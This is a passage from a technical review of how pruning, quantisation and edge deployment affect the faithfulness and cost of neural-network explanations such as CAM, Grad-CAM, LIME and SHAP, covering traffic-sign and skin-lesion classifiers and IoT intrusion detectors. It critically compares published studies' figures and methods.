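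The shape of the removed region also matters. In an experiment on bird photographs, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* compared two ways of removing 30 per cent of a picture at random before retraining the network. Accuracy was 72.7 per cent when scattered pixels were removed and 43.8 per cent when one rectangle was removed. This would explain why blurred maps score better on ROAD, since blurring makes the removed regions more compact. If pruning does produce maps with more connected outlines, their ROAD curves could become steeper for that reason alone.

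The easiest remedy is a random baseline for each network, which only takes a second run of the same test. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) used one when comparing an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a network trained on noisy pictures and a Bayesian network, which treats its weights as uncertain. The robust networks' maps looked more convincing but were not, in general, more faithful. This conclusion relies on a new test that adds a scaled copy of the map to the picture and measures how far accuracy falls. For gradient maps, this is close to an attack, so the test is probably biased against networks that resist attacks.

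The normalisation of Edin and colleagues is more thorough but needs far more computation. Their faster version keeps $B$ candidate orders, usually 5, and takes about $BN^2$ forward passes for $N$ inputs. A 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 pixels, so it needs over 5 million passes. Treating the picture as 64 square patches reduces the number to about 20,000, which a server could manage for a modest sample of pictures.

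### Robustness and savings on the device

Suwal and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for any of their networks, including the adversarially trained ones. Pruning can therefore replace adversarial training only for improving the maps, if it does improve them. An ordinary network usually has almost no resistance to PGD, and removing the smallest fifth of its weights is unlikely to create any. The study also does not include a network that is both adversarially trained and pruned, which a car maker would probably want. Some pruning methods preserve robustness, but their effect on the maps of a sign classifier remains untested.

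The study also gives no running times, memory use or energy figures. Its pruning uses a mask that sets the chosen weights to zero, so the network keeps its full size and runs no faster on an ordinary processor. Storing only the remaining weights saves little memory at this level of pruning. A hundred 8-bit weights take 800 bits. After removing 20 of them, the other 80 take 640 bits and recording their positions takes another 100, for a total of 740 bits, a saving of 7.5 per cent.

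Filter pruning can help more if engineers rebuild the network without the removed filters. Most layers then have 10 per cent fewer inputs and outputs, so they need 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the multiplications. At best, a classification that took 50 milliseconds would take about 41. But filter pruning also reduced accuracy the most on both collections when it was done before training. Engineers usually have to remove much more than 10 per cent to fit a network on a small chip, so the effect of heavier pruning matters more in practice.

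### Heavier pruning

In a second experiment, the same group pruned up to 70 per cent of the weights in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*). They removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained the network again, repeating the cycle until they had pruned the desired share. Clean accuracy barely changed. It was 84.2 per cent without pruning, 85.6 per cent with 30 per cent of the weights removed and 84.0 per cent with 70 per cent removed.

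Light pruning made the maps sparser here, unlike for the traffic signs, perhaps because the repeated retraining gave the network more opportunity to change what it relied on. The Gini index peaked at about 10 per cent pruning for the vanilla gradient and 20 per cent for Integrated Gradients. The AOPC of the vanilla gradient was highest at 20 per cent pruning. For Integrated Gradients it hardly changed up to 20 per cent, then rose to its maximum at 50 to 70 per cent.

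At 50 per cent pruning and above, however, background noise returned to the maps. Among the pruned networks, the Integrated Gradients maps were therefore noisiest where their faithfulness score was best. Noisy maps can be faithful, but the score would also improve if the network had become more sensitive to missing pixels. Suwal and colleagues don't report a random baseline that could distinguish between these explanations.

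The study also examined the network with CRAFT, a method that finds recurring visual patterns, or concepts. CRAFT cuts the pictures of a class into patches, records the network's activations for each patch and breaks the activations down into a small number of shared components. It then varies the strength of each component to measure how much the output changes. For the class "parachute", the unpruned network's most important concept was a brightly coloured canopy against a blue sky. With 10 or 20 per cent pruning, the main concepts still showed parachutes. From 30 per cent, they began to mix with water, cloth folds and unrelated textures, and at 70 per cent most were mixed or irrelevant. This is a visual assessment of one class, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

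Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, are more optimistic about heavy pruning. They studied networks that perform several tasks on the same picture of an indoor or street scene, such as labelling every pixel and estimating distances. They explained the outputs with versions of Grad-CAM and measured faithfulness by removing segments of the picture in order of importance. With unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, the faithfulness scores stayed largely stable up to 90 per cent pruning. With structured pruning, which removes channels or filters, they fell sooner for some tasks. The scores for distance estimates remained stable up to about 75 per cent.

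Demetriou and colleagues consider the risk from unfaithful explanations negligible because accuracy fell at about the same point, and nobody would use such an inaccurate network. But their comparison between kinds of pruning is uncertain because they used a different network or training set-up for each. Their scores also come from different networks at each level of pruning, so the networks' growing fragility could have hidden a decline in the maps' quality. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so they may be less sensitive to pruning than the pixel-level maps in the ImageNette experiment.

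In 2023, David Weber and colleagues found that people preferred the maps of a moderately pruned VGG-16 to those of the original. But in 2024, Hanxiao Tan showed that removing seemingly unimportant neurons without fine-tuning can make explanations collapse while the predictions stay the same. Together with the blurred parachute concepts at nearly unchanged accuracy, this is evidence against relying on accuracy to reveal damaged explanations. A maker who prunes a sign classifier by half or more should test the explanations on the pruned network, with a random-removal curve beside each ROAD curve.

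## Heat maps for a quantised network on a microcontroller

Most microcontroller software cannot compute gradients, which rules out Grad-CAM and pixel-level saliency maps on the chip. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for choosing among the remaining methods. Their target is a generic Cortex-M7, a fairly powerful microcontroller design, with 512 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of storage. They trained the network, a compact image classifier called MobileNetV3-Small, to sort close-up photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses.

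The network classified 66.8 per cent of the 2,004 test pictures correctly. About 67 per cent of the pictures in this collection show ordinary moles, so a program that labelled every picture "mole" would score about the same. Dehghani and colleagues gave rare diagnoses more weight in training, so the network probably does more than label everything a mole, but its heat maps still explain the output of a weak classifier.

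### A heat map without a backward pass

The original CAM requires a network that averages each of its last feature maps to a single number and computes the score of a class as a weighted sum of these averages. Adding first and averaging afterwards gives the same score:

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_k(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i M_c(i),\qquad M_c(i)=\sum_k w_k^c A_k(i)$$

Here $A_k(i)$ is the value of feature map $k$ in cell $i$, $N$ is the number of cells and $w_k^c$ is the map's weight for class $c$. The values $M_c(i)$ form the heat map. Many networks also add a constant to the score, which the heat map omits because it has no location.

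Suppose there are two feature maps of four cells each, with weights of 2 and 1 for the class "forklift":

$$2\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\3&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&6\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two feature maps average 1.5 and 1.75, so the score is 2 × 1.5 + 1.75 = 4.75. The four cells of the heat map also average 4.75, and the top left cell accounts for more than half of their total.

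Grad-CAM would run a backward pass to find the weights. The slope of the score is 2/4 = 0.5 for every cell of the first feature map and 1/4 = 0.25 for every cell of the second. These are the weights already stored on the chip, 2 and 1, divided by 4, so the chip can use the stored weights and skip the backward pass. This shortcut fails if another layer with an activation function sits between the averages and the scores.

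In MobileNetV3-Small, the last convolutional layer outputs 576 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. A CAM takes 49 × 576 = 28,224 multiplications, about 0.05 per cent of the network's roughly 56 million. The program only has to read the feature maps before it overwrites them. At one byte per value, the maps take up 27.6 kilobytes, exactly what Dehghani and colleagues estimate for CAM. They assume 184 kilobytes are free after setting aside 128 for the system and 200 for the network. The network's 200 kilobytes looks low, since the 8-bit input picture takes about 150 and the first layer's output another 200, but the chip can free both long before it computes the heat map.

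### Four ways to simplify the map

All the variants of CAM alter the finished map. The table shows the effect of each on the four cells of the example, whose values have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is based on the assumption that shrinking a map averages its cells.

| Method | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | leaves the map as it is | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0 |
| Binary-CAM | sets cells above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0 | threshold 0.5: 1, 1, 0, 0 |
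| TopK-CAM | keeps a fixed share of the strongest cells and sets the rest to 0 | a quarter: 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Micro-CAM | shrinks the map to a chosen size | 1 by 1: 0.475 for the whole picture |
| LR-CAM | divides the map's width and height by a chosen factor | factor 2: 0.475 for the whole picture |

Dehghani and colleagues tested 67 settings, including combinations of TopK and Binary, but at most 55 of them can produce different maps. Micro-CAM with a requested size of 7 to 10 is the same as CAM, because the original map has only 7 by 7 cells. LR-CAM leaves a single cell for every factor of 4 or more.

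To measure faithfulness, Dehghani and colleagues split each picture into 196 patches and blurred them in 20 steps, starting with those the map ranked highest. They recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell, then ran the test in reverse, restoring patches to a blurred picture. To measure stability under input changes, they shifted each picture by up to six pixels, added slight noise and measured the structural similarity of the maps. They did not check whether the prediction stayed the same.

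| Setting | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Micro-CAM, 6 by 6 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Micro-CAM, 4 by 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| TopK-CAM, 46 per cent of cells | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| TopK-CAM, 4 per cent of cells | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Binary-CAM, threshold 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Binary-CAM, threshold 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Micro-CAM, a single cell | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The faithfulness score averages three measures, each rescaled so that the worst of the 67 settings gets 0 and the best gets 1. Two of them are nearly the same measure. One is the area under the curve that falls as patches are removed, and the other, AOPC, is the original score minus that curve's average height. These two add up to about 2.3 for every setting in the table, so the faithfulness score counts the removal test twice and the restoring test once.

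The one-cell map contains no information about location, so it can serve as an accidental baseline. Blurring patches in its arbitrary order lowered the class score by 0.93 on average, compared with 1.33 in CAM's order. CAM finds regions that are important to this network's output, but its advantage over the baseline is smaller than it appears from the rescaled scores of 0.94 and 0.05.

### Pareto selection and the three profiles

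No setting was best on faithfulness, stability and estimated cost at once, so Dehghani and colleagues discarded a setting only if another matched or beat it on all three and was clearly better on at least one. The remaining settings form the Pareto set. Binary-CAM with a threshold of 0.6 has a faithfulness of 0.73, a stability of 0.86 and a cost of 0.168. CAM is more faithful and has a lower cost of 0.150, but it is less stable, so both stay in the set. A hypothetical setting with a faithfulness of 0.70, a stability of 0.84 and a cost of 0.20 would be discarded because this Binary-CAM setting is better on all three. Pareto selection can still keep useless maps. For example, a one-cell map survives because it never changes, so no other map can be more stable.

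Three profiles weight faithfulness, stability and resource use to reflect what different users want. The clinical profile weights them at 45, 40 and 15 per cent, the TinyML profile at 20, 20 and 60, and the balanced profile at about a third each. For each profile, the language model GPT-4.1 mini first proposed up to five methods, and fixed rules removed those that could not run on the chip, such as Grad-CAM. After the tests, GPT-4.1 mini made the final choice from the Pareto set, subject to further rules. It chose CAM for the clinical profile. For the other two, it chose CAM together with Binary-CAM at a threshold of 0.6, with Binary-CAM at 0.5 as a fallback.

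The rules require the most faithful setting for the clinical profile, which is CAM whatever the weights are. Applying the weights to the published values gives a total of about 0.61 for Binary-CAM with a threshold of 0.9, and 0.60 for CAM. A few lines of ordinary code could have made the same choice as the language model.

The cost score also magnifies small differences in running time. Running time makes up 85 per cent of the score and is rescaled so that the fastest setting gets 0 and the slowest gets 1. The published figures imply that in the TinyML runs these two settings were only about half a millisecond apart, out of a total of 43 milliseconds.

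### Running times

Dehghani and colleagues timed a batch of 16 images. The network and CAM together took 43.2 to 45.4 milliseconds, depending on the series of runs. Binary-CAM added 0.005 to 0.011 milliseconds, TopK-CAM added 0.125, and Micro-CAM with 5 by 5 cells added 0.203. They do not name the computer they used, and they warn against treating these figures as latencies on the Cortex-M7. Their memory figures are estimates, and they report no energy measurements.

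Counting multiplications gives a rough estimate of speed on the chip. At 400 megahertz and two clock cycles per multiplication, the network would take about 0.28 seconds per picture and CAM about 0.14 milliseconds. The variants would probably add so little time that speed is no reason to prefer one over another. Output size might be a reason, since a 7 by 7 Binary-CAM fits into 49 bits, which a gate camera could send with every alarm over even a very slow radio link.

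### What quantisation does to the map

MobileNetV3-Small has nearly a million weights without its original classifier. They take up almost 4 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, twice the chip's storage, so the network fits only after quantisation. Dehghani and colleagues do not report quantising the network whose heat maps they scored.

Rounding can change a heat map directly. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.30 and 0.24. On an 8-bit scale from −1 to 1, with steps of 1/127, they become 0.299 and 0.236. On a 4-bit scale with steps of 1/7, both become 0.286, so the two feature maps count equally. Rounding in earlier layers also changes the feature maps themselves.

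Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, measured the combined effect in five well-known networks. They trained each one to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. They then quantised the weights to 8 and 4 bits without further training, rounding them so that each layer's output stayed close to the original. The table shows attribution agreement, measured as the average correlation between the original network's maps and the quantised network's.

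| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The large networks at the top kept their maps best, but even in 8-bit form they are far too big for a microcontroller. The two at the bottom were the only compact designs. Rabbi and colleagues also compared the top fifth of the pixels, measuring overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. For EfficientNet-B0, the LIME maps overlapped by 0.14 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 4 bits, barely more than the 0.11 expected from two random selections.

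For the gate camera, the Grad-CAM columns matter most. All of these networks except VGG19 end in averages and a weighted sum, so Grad-CAM should give nearly the same map as CAM. MobileNetV3-Small shares many components with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, so a reasonable guess for its correlation at 8 bits is 0.7 to 0.8. The true value could be lower, because Rabbi and colleagues rounded only the weights, while microcontroller software usually rounds the feature maps too.

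They argue that accuracy is a poor guide to whether explanations survive quantisation. They report only a small loss of accuracy but give no figures for individual networks, so readers cannot compare each network's loss of accuracy with the change in its explanations.

### Whether the 8-bit map is faithful

A quantised network's heat map may differ from the original network's map and still describe the quantised network correctly. Rabbi and colleagues tested this separately by blacking out the highest-ranked regions and by restoring them to a blurred picture. The table shows the area under the restoring curve minus the area under the removal curve, where both curves track the network's confidence. A larger difference indicates a more faithful map.

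| Network | Grad-CAM: 32, 8 and 4 bits | LIME: 32, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.37 / 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 0.34 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 / 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 0.09 / 0.09 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.31 / 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 / 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.18 / 0.14 |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantisation preserves faithfulness. The Grad-CAM results support this, since no gap shrank by more than 0.02. The LIME results support it less well, since at 4 bits VGG19 lost about a fifth of its gap and ResNet18 about a third.

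Similarity to the original network's maps was not a reliable guide to faithfulness. The 8-bit EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps hardly resembled the original's but were at least as faithful by this test, while the 4-bit VGG19's maps correlated with the original's at 0.83 but were clearly less faithful. For MobileNetV2, the original LIME maps had a gap of only 0.06, so the low agreement may just be a difference between uninformative maps. Comparison with a random order of removal would have helped here too, because the test fills removed regions with black but restores regions to a blurred picture, so even a useless map can produce a gap.

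An operator at the gate can therefore probably trust an 8-bit CAM about as much as the original network's map. The 8-bit map describes the network that raised the alarm. But if an inspector approved the original network because its maps looked sensible, that approval does not carry over to the 8-bit version.

Rabbi and colleagues also compared the two networks' Grad-CAM maps for pictures that the original classified correctly and the quantised version did not. These maps were negatively correlated on average, and they infer that the quantised network had used different regions. A simpler explanation may be that in a network with two classes, evidence for one is largely evidence against the other. If two cells support pizza with strengths of 3 and −1, they support steak with strengths of −3 and 1. If each map is computed for the class its own network chose, the maps will look opposed even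 when both networks respond to the same regions in nearly the same way.

### Training a compressed network to keep its maps

A manufacturer can also make agreement part of the training. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, add a penalty while they retrain the compressed network:

$$L+\beta\left\|\frac{M_s}{\|M_s\|_2}-\frac{M_t}{\|M_t\|_2}\right\|_2$$

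$L$ is the ordinary loss, $M_t$ is the Grad-CAM map of the original network, $M_s$ is that of the compressed network, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each map is divided by its length, so only the relative values of its cells matter. If the original's map has two cells with values 3 and 4, a map with 6 and 8 incurs no penalty, while one with 4 and 3 is at a distance of 0.28. Park and colleagues' most elaborate version randomly leaves out some feature maps at each step so that the compressed network doesn't learn only a superficial copy.

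They tested the method with a VGG16 network on photographs of everyday objects, some of which came with hand-drawn outlines. The table includes only photographs that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Weights | Similarity to original map | Map's peak inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2 million | – | 80.2% |
| Distilled | 0.29 million | 0.56 | 67.3% |
| Distilled, with penalty | 0.29 million | 0.84 | 79.1% |
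| Pruned by 97 per cent | 0.53 million | 0.79 | 75.4% |
| Pruned by 97 per cent, with penalty | 0.53 million | 0.92 | 79.3% |

The similarity is the cosine between the two maps. The penalty also improved the predictions. Mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks the right labels, rose from 76.9 to 80.9 for the distilled network and from 87.4 to 90.0 for the pruned one. On ImageNet, Park and colleagues pruned less heavily, and the maps stayed closer to the original network's maps but still matched the objects less well. When they removed 60 per cent of the weights, a score for the overlap between map and object, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 81.6 to 76.0 without the penalty and to 80.9 with it.

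Park and colleagues also ran a removal test on a distilled network a quarter of the original width, because a peak inside the object is not evidence of faithfulness. They deleted the highest-ranked pixels and retrained a separate classifier on the damaged images. The maps from the network trained with the penalty did almost as well as the original network's. But the shape of the deleted regions can influence this kind of test, as the work on ROAD showed, so the result gives only moderate support for faithfulness.

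With 8-bit weights, the smallest of these networks would take up about 290 kilobytes, which is small enough for a microcontroller. Park and colleagues expect their penalty to work with any compression method that includes retraining, such as quantisation, but they tested only pruning and distillation. In *Saliency Assisted Quantization for Neural Networks*, Rezabeyk, Beigzad and colleagues (2024) combined saliency-guided training with quantisation during training. They tested 2-bit and 4-bit networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and report that both accuracy and the clarity of the saliency maps declined as the number of bits fell.

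### Sending the request elsewhere

A stronger machine could compute the heat maps for a camera, using methods that need gradients or a thousand network calls. It should run the same 8-bit network as the camera. A map from the full-precision original would explain a different network, and the correlations above show how much the two networks' maps can differ.

Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, add a store of earlier explanations. When a request arrives, the server summarises the input as a list of numbers and searches the store for a similar input. If both inputs get the same prediction, the server returns the stored explanation. Otherwise it computes a new one.

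With a store of explanations, the average response took 42 milliseconds. Without one, it took 68 milliseconds on a nearby server, 95 in the cloud and 127 on the device. The store answered 72 per cent of requests, and its explanations scored 0.923 for faithfulness, compared with 0.945 for new ones from the cloud. The devices were Raspberry Pis, Jetson Nanos and small Intel computers, and the servers had T4 graphics processors. Singh and Roy describe their three scenarios, in factories, vehicles and patient monitoring, as real-world deployments but do not say whether they simulated any part. They give no energy figures.

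Singh and Roy report 127 milliseconds for one LIME explanation, but they also write that LIME needs more than 1,000 network calls, which leaves about 0.13 milliseconds per call. A small model of vital signs could run that fast on a Raspberry Pi, but an image classifier almost certainly could not.

Reusing stored explanations is also riskier for heat maps than for lists of important measurements. Two pictures of a forklift at the gate can have similar content and the same label even if the forklift is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The server could then reuse the first picture's map for the second, where it would highlight an empty area. Singh and Roy's algorithm includes a quick check that compares the explanation's predictions with the network's on 15 altered inputs, but it runs only when the network has changed since the server stored the explanation. The store also helps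 least with unusual pictures, which an operator is most likely to ask about.

Singh and Roy note that devices with less than 1 gigabyte of memory may struggle to run the client software, so a microcontroller would need a gateway to make the request. Uploading the gate camera's 19-kilobyte picture at 1 megabit per second alone takes 0.15 seconds, about a thousand times the estimate for computing CAM on the chip. Offloading makes sense when the operator needs a finer map than CAM can produce.

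### Special hardware

Another option is a chip that computes explanations with less energy. *ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) uses multipliers with simpler circuits that make small errors. For example, a circuit can approximate $(1+a)(1+b)$ as $1+a+b$ by leaving out $ab$. It then gives 1.75 for 1.25 × 1.5 instead of 1.875, an error of about 7 per cent. The paper's multiplier has 11 levels of precision, and an optimisation program picks the level. The paper applies it to Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and a method that fits a simpler model to the network.

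Power consumption fell by nearly half in a circuit simulation for the TPU, Google's type of AI chip, and in an estimate for the GPU, but the saving was not measured on a physical device. Running times, measured on the cloud service Google Colab, hardly changed. Integrated Gradients for a VGG16 took 4.77 seconds per ten pictures on a data-centre TPU with the approximate method and 4.70 seconds with exact arithmetic. Siddique and colleagues are targeting Google's much smaller Edge TPU but did not test one. Existing chips could not benefit from the new multiplier because it is a different circuit.

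The evidence on map quality is limited. For the example picture, Siddique and colleagues report correlations between −0.005 and 0.025 at all the levels shown, including the one they describe as being as accurate as a 32-bit multiplier. They call the correlation at that level good, although a value so close to zero normally means no relationship. They also report that level 1 captured the important features and level 2 suppressed them, so the maps did not improve steadily with precision.

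| Option | Reported time | Energy | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, including the network | 43 to 45 ms for 16 pictures | not measured | unnamed computer, not the target chip |
| New explanation from a nearby server | 68 ms | not measured | described as real deployments |
| Server with stored explanations | 42 ms on average | not measured | described as real deployments |
| Integrated Gradients with approximate multipliers | 0.48 s per picture | nearly half the power | times from a cloud service, power from circuit simulation |

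The times come from different networks and machines, so they cannot be used to rank the options. For an ordinary alarm, CAM on the chip is the obvious choice because it needs so little arithmetic, though its exact running time there is still unmeasured.

Dehghani, Rabbi, Park, Singh, Siddique and their co-authors do not report using an adversarially trained network in any of these five studies. A gate camera that has to resist attacks would need one, but the training might improve its heat maps less than the pixel-level results suggest. In the ImageNet comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, robust training made no significant difference to class activation maps, the type of heat map that a microcontroller can compute most easily.

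## Intrusion detection on an Internet-of-Things gateway

An intrusion detector on a gateway classifies the traffic of the cameras, locks and sensors behind it as benign or malicious. Its input is a table with one row for each flow (a short stretch of traffic) and a few dozen columns for features such as packet rate, average packet size and the time between packets. Judging the detector's explanations takes measurements, because nobody can tell at a glance whether it should have ranked the time between packets above packet size. With an image, an operator can at least see whether a heat map highlights the forklift.

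*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) describes how a Linux gateway could use such explanations. An ordinary program classifies each flow, explains the suspicious ones and chooses a response. A small routine in the operating system's kernel then slows or drops the packets. Every block expires after a set time. An explanation might show that a camera has sent connection requests to an unusual number of addresses, which helps an administrator decide whether to lift the block. The paper reports no measurements of this design. Tolay's *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) measures how long explanations take, how stable they are and how many a detector can skip.

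### Time per explanation

Tolay used CICIoT2023, a public dataset from a test network with 105 devices and 33 types of attack. It has 46.8 million rows with 39 features each, but 54.8 per cent of the rows are exact copies of others. A random split would put identical flows into both the training and test sets. Tolay therefore kept one copy of each flow and dropped those with conflicting labels, which left 20.6 million. Almost 95 per cent of the remaining test flows are attacks, so Tolay also built a test set with equal numbers of attack and benign flows.

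Logistic regression, a linear model, misclassified 31 per cent of the benign flows as attacks. A single decision tree did much better, as did two models that combine many trees. A random forest averages trees trained on random samples of the data, while XGBoost adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Tolay explained all three tree-based models with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that calculates Shapley values directly from the structure of the trees instead of sampling. The detection rates below come from the balanced test.

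| | Single tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 1 | 150 | 300 |
| Greatest depth | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Attacks detected | 97.2% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Benign flows misclassified | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Size of the model | 0.5 MB | 22.5 MB | 0.9 MB |
| One explanation on its own | 1.3 ms | 126 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Each explanation in a batch of 5,000 | 1.1 ms | 140 ms | 0.29 ms |

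In the large batch, the random forest's explanations took 476 times as long as XGBoost's, although the two models detect attacks about equally well. The forest has 150 trees and took 124 times as long as the single tree, roughly as expected. XGBoost has twice as many trees as the forest, but they are shallow, and TreeSHAP's running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, while one of depth 20 can have many thousands.

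The ratio of explanation time to prediction time can be misleading. Explaining 5,000 flows took 13,000 times as long as classifying them for the single tree, compared with 358 times for XGBoost. The single tree's ratio is higher mainly because it classifies flows extremely fast. Explaining all 5,000 flows took it only 5.6 seconds.

All these times come from a Windows PC with an Intel Core 7 processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. Tolay notes that they don't show whether a gateway could keep up.

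### Stability and usefulness

To test stability, Tolay added noise to 100 flows, half of them attacks. The noise affected only nine continuous features, such as packet rate, and its scale was 1 per cent of each feature's interquartile range. Tolay counted an altered flow only if the prediction stayed the same and the estimated probability of an attack changed by no more than 0.05.

One measure of stability was the overlap between the five most important features before and after the noise, calculated as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If one feature out of five changes, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. That was the median for XGBoost, so even this slight noise typically replaced one of the five features. The other two models had a median of 1. The random forest had the slowest explanations but also the most stable, with a mean overlap across flows of 0.89,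 compared with 0.87 for the single tree and 0.78 for XGBoost.

Explanations of attacks changed more than those of benign flows. For the single tree, the average cosine similarity between the complete lists of scores was 0.999 for benign flows and 0.909 for attacks. This is unfortunate because administrators mostly read explanations of suspected attacks. The test used random noise, so an attacker who searched for the most damaging change could probably alter the explanations more.

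XGBoost's built-in importance scores fell mostly on a feature called Number, which has a median of 10 for benign flows and 100 for attacks. When Tolay retrained the model without it, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.98560 to 0.98557, so other features evidently carry the same information. The round medians suggest that Number reflects how the dataset's makers grouped packets into rows, although Tolay leaves open whether it reveals the label. An explanation that ranks Number first could therefore be stable and faithful to the model without helping an administrator understand the attack.

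### Choosing which flows to explain

Tolay compared five rules for deciding which flows to explain. Explaining every flow took the most work. Explaining only alerts (flows the model classified as attacks) saved about half the work on the balanced test but explained none of the attacks the model missed. Explaining only uncertain cases (flows with an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.6) saved more than 99.5 per cent of the work but explained almost no attacks. Explaining both alerts and uncertain cases included only a few of the missed attacks, because the model was usually confident when it missed one.

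The last rule is to explain every alert, plus any other flow whose attack probability exceeds a low threshold. Tolay set the threshold so that about 95 per cent of the attacks the classifier missed in separate validation data would exceed it. For XGBoost, the threshold was 0.0065. The rule avoided 23.5 per cent of the explanations on the balanced test and 2.6 per cent on the attack-heavy one. Lowering the target to 90 per cent raised these figures to 32.2 and 3.7 per cent.

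Tolay counts a missed attack as covered if the detector explains it, but an explanation doesn't reveal that the model was wrong. The published rates imply that under this rule the detector explained about 90,500 flows in the balanced test that XGBoost had classified as benign, and that only about 4,300 of them were attacks. An administrator would have to study about 20 explanations of harmless flows for each missed attack. Tolay did not test whether people can find missed attacks this way.

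Traffic on real networks is usually mostly benign, which changes the savings again. Suppose a gateway handles 100 flows per second, one of which is an attack. Its processor takes ten times as long as Tolay's PC, and explanations can use up to 100 milliseconds of each second. XGBoost then detects 0.97 attacks and raises 0.0046 × 99 = 0.46 false alarms per second, or 1.43 alerts in total. Explaining them at 33 milliseconds each takes 47 milliseconds per second, which is within the limit. The table applies the same calculation to all three models.

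| | Single tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per second | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 50% | 19% | 32% |
| Time to explain alerts only | 24 ms | 1,500 ms | 47 ms |
| Time with the low threshold, 95% target | 880 ms | 69,600 ms | 1,780 ms |

The low threshold puts every model over the time budget because it also selects more than half of the benign flows. Explaining XGBoost's flows in batches of 100 would reduce its time to about 190 milliseconds, which is still too long. For the random forest, explaining the alerts alone exceeds the budget.

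At 1.4 alerts per second, XGBoost would produce more than 120,000 explanations a day, far more than anyone could read. Explaining at most one alert per device per minute would be more sensible. With 20 devices, that is at most one explanation every three seconds, which would take 11 milliseconds of computation per second for XGBoost and about 420 for the random forest. A gateway could also leave the explanations to a server, since the 39 features of a flow take up only 156 bytes as 32-bit numbers and are much quicker to send than an image.

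### Recognising attacks by their explanations

An attacker may alter malicious traffic slightly so that the detector classifies it as benign. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) use explanations to catch such traffic in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*. They expect the alteration to change which features the detector relies on, even if the features' values hardly change.

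1. Train a neural network to classify flows as benign or malicious.
2. Compute the SHAP values of unaltered flows. The 39 values for a flow are its fingerprint.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on these fingerprints.
4. For each new flow, compute the fingerprint and raise an alarm if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly.

Suppose fingerprints have three values and the autoencoder reconstructs (0.50, 0.30, 0.00) as (0.48, 0.29, 0.01). The squared errors add up to 0.0006, below the threshold of 0.02. If it reconstructs an unusual fingerprint of (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) as (0.49, 0.25, 0.05), the total is 0.145 and the flow counts as adversarial. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold so that 99 per cent of the unaltered flows in their validation data fell below it.

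The tests used part of the CICIoT2023 dataset, with 10,000 unaltered flows and 10,000 altered flows for each of three attacks: FGSM, PGD, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the classification. The method was compared with a model trained on FGSM examples.

| | SHAP fingerprints | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unaltered flows | 45 | 265 |
| Missed, FGSM | 52 | 1,023 |
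| Missed, PGD | 0 | 790 |
| Missed, DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 |

These figures are impressive, but several details of the study weaken them. Sharma and colleagues say in one place that the comparison model was trained on FGSM examples and in another that it was trained only on clean data. They list identical SHAP values under FGSM and DeepFool for all 39 features, which two different attacks would be very unlikely to produce. They also don't mention removing duplicates, so many of their unaltered test flows may be copies of training flows, which would make false alarms look rarer.

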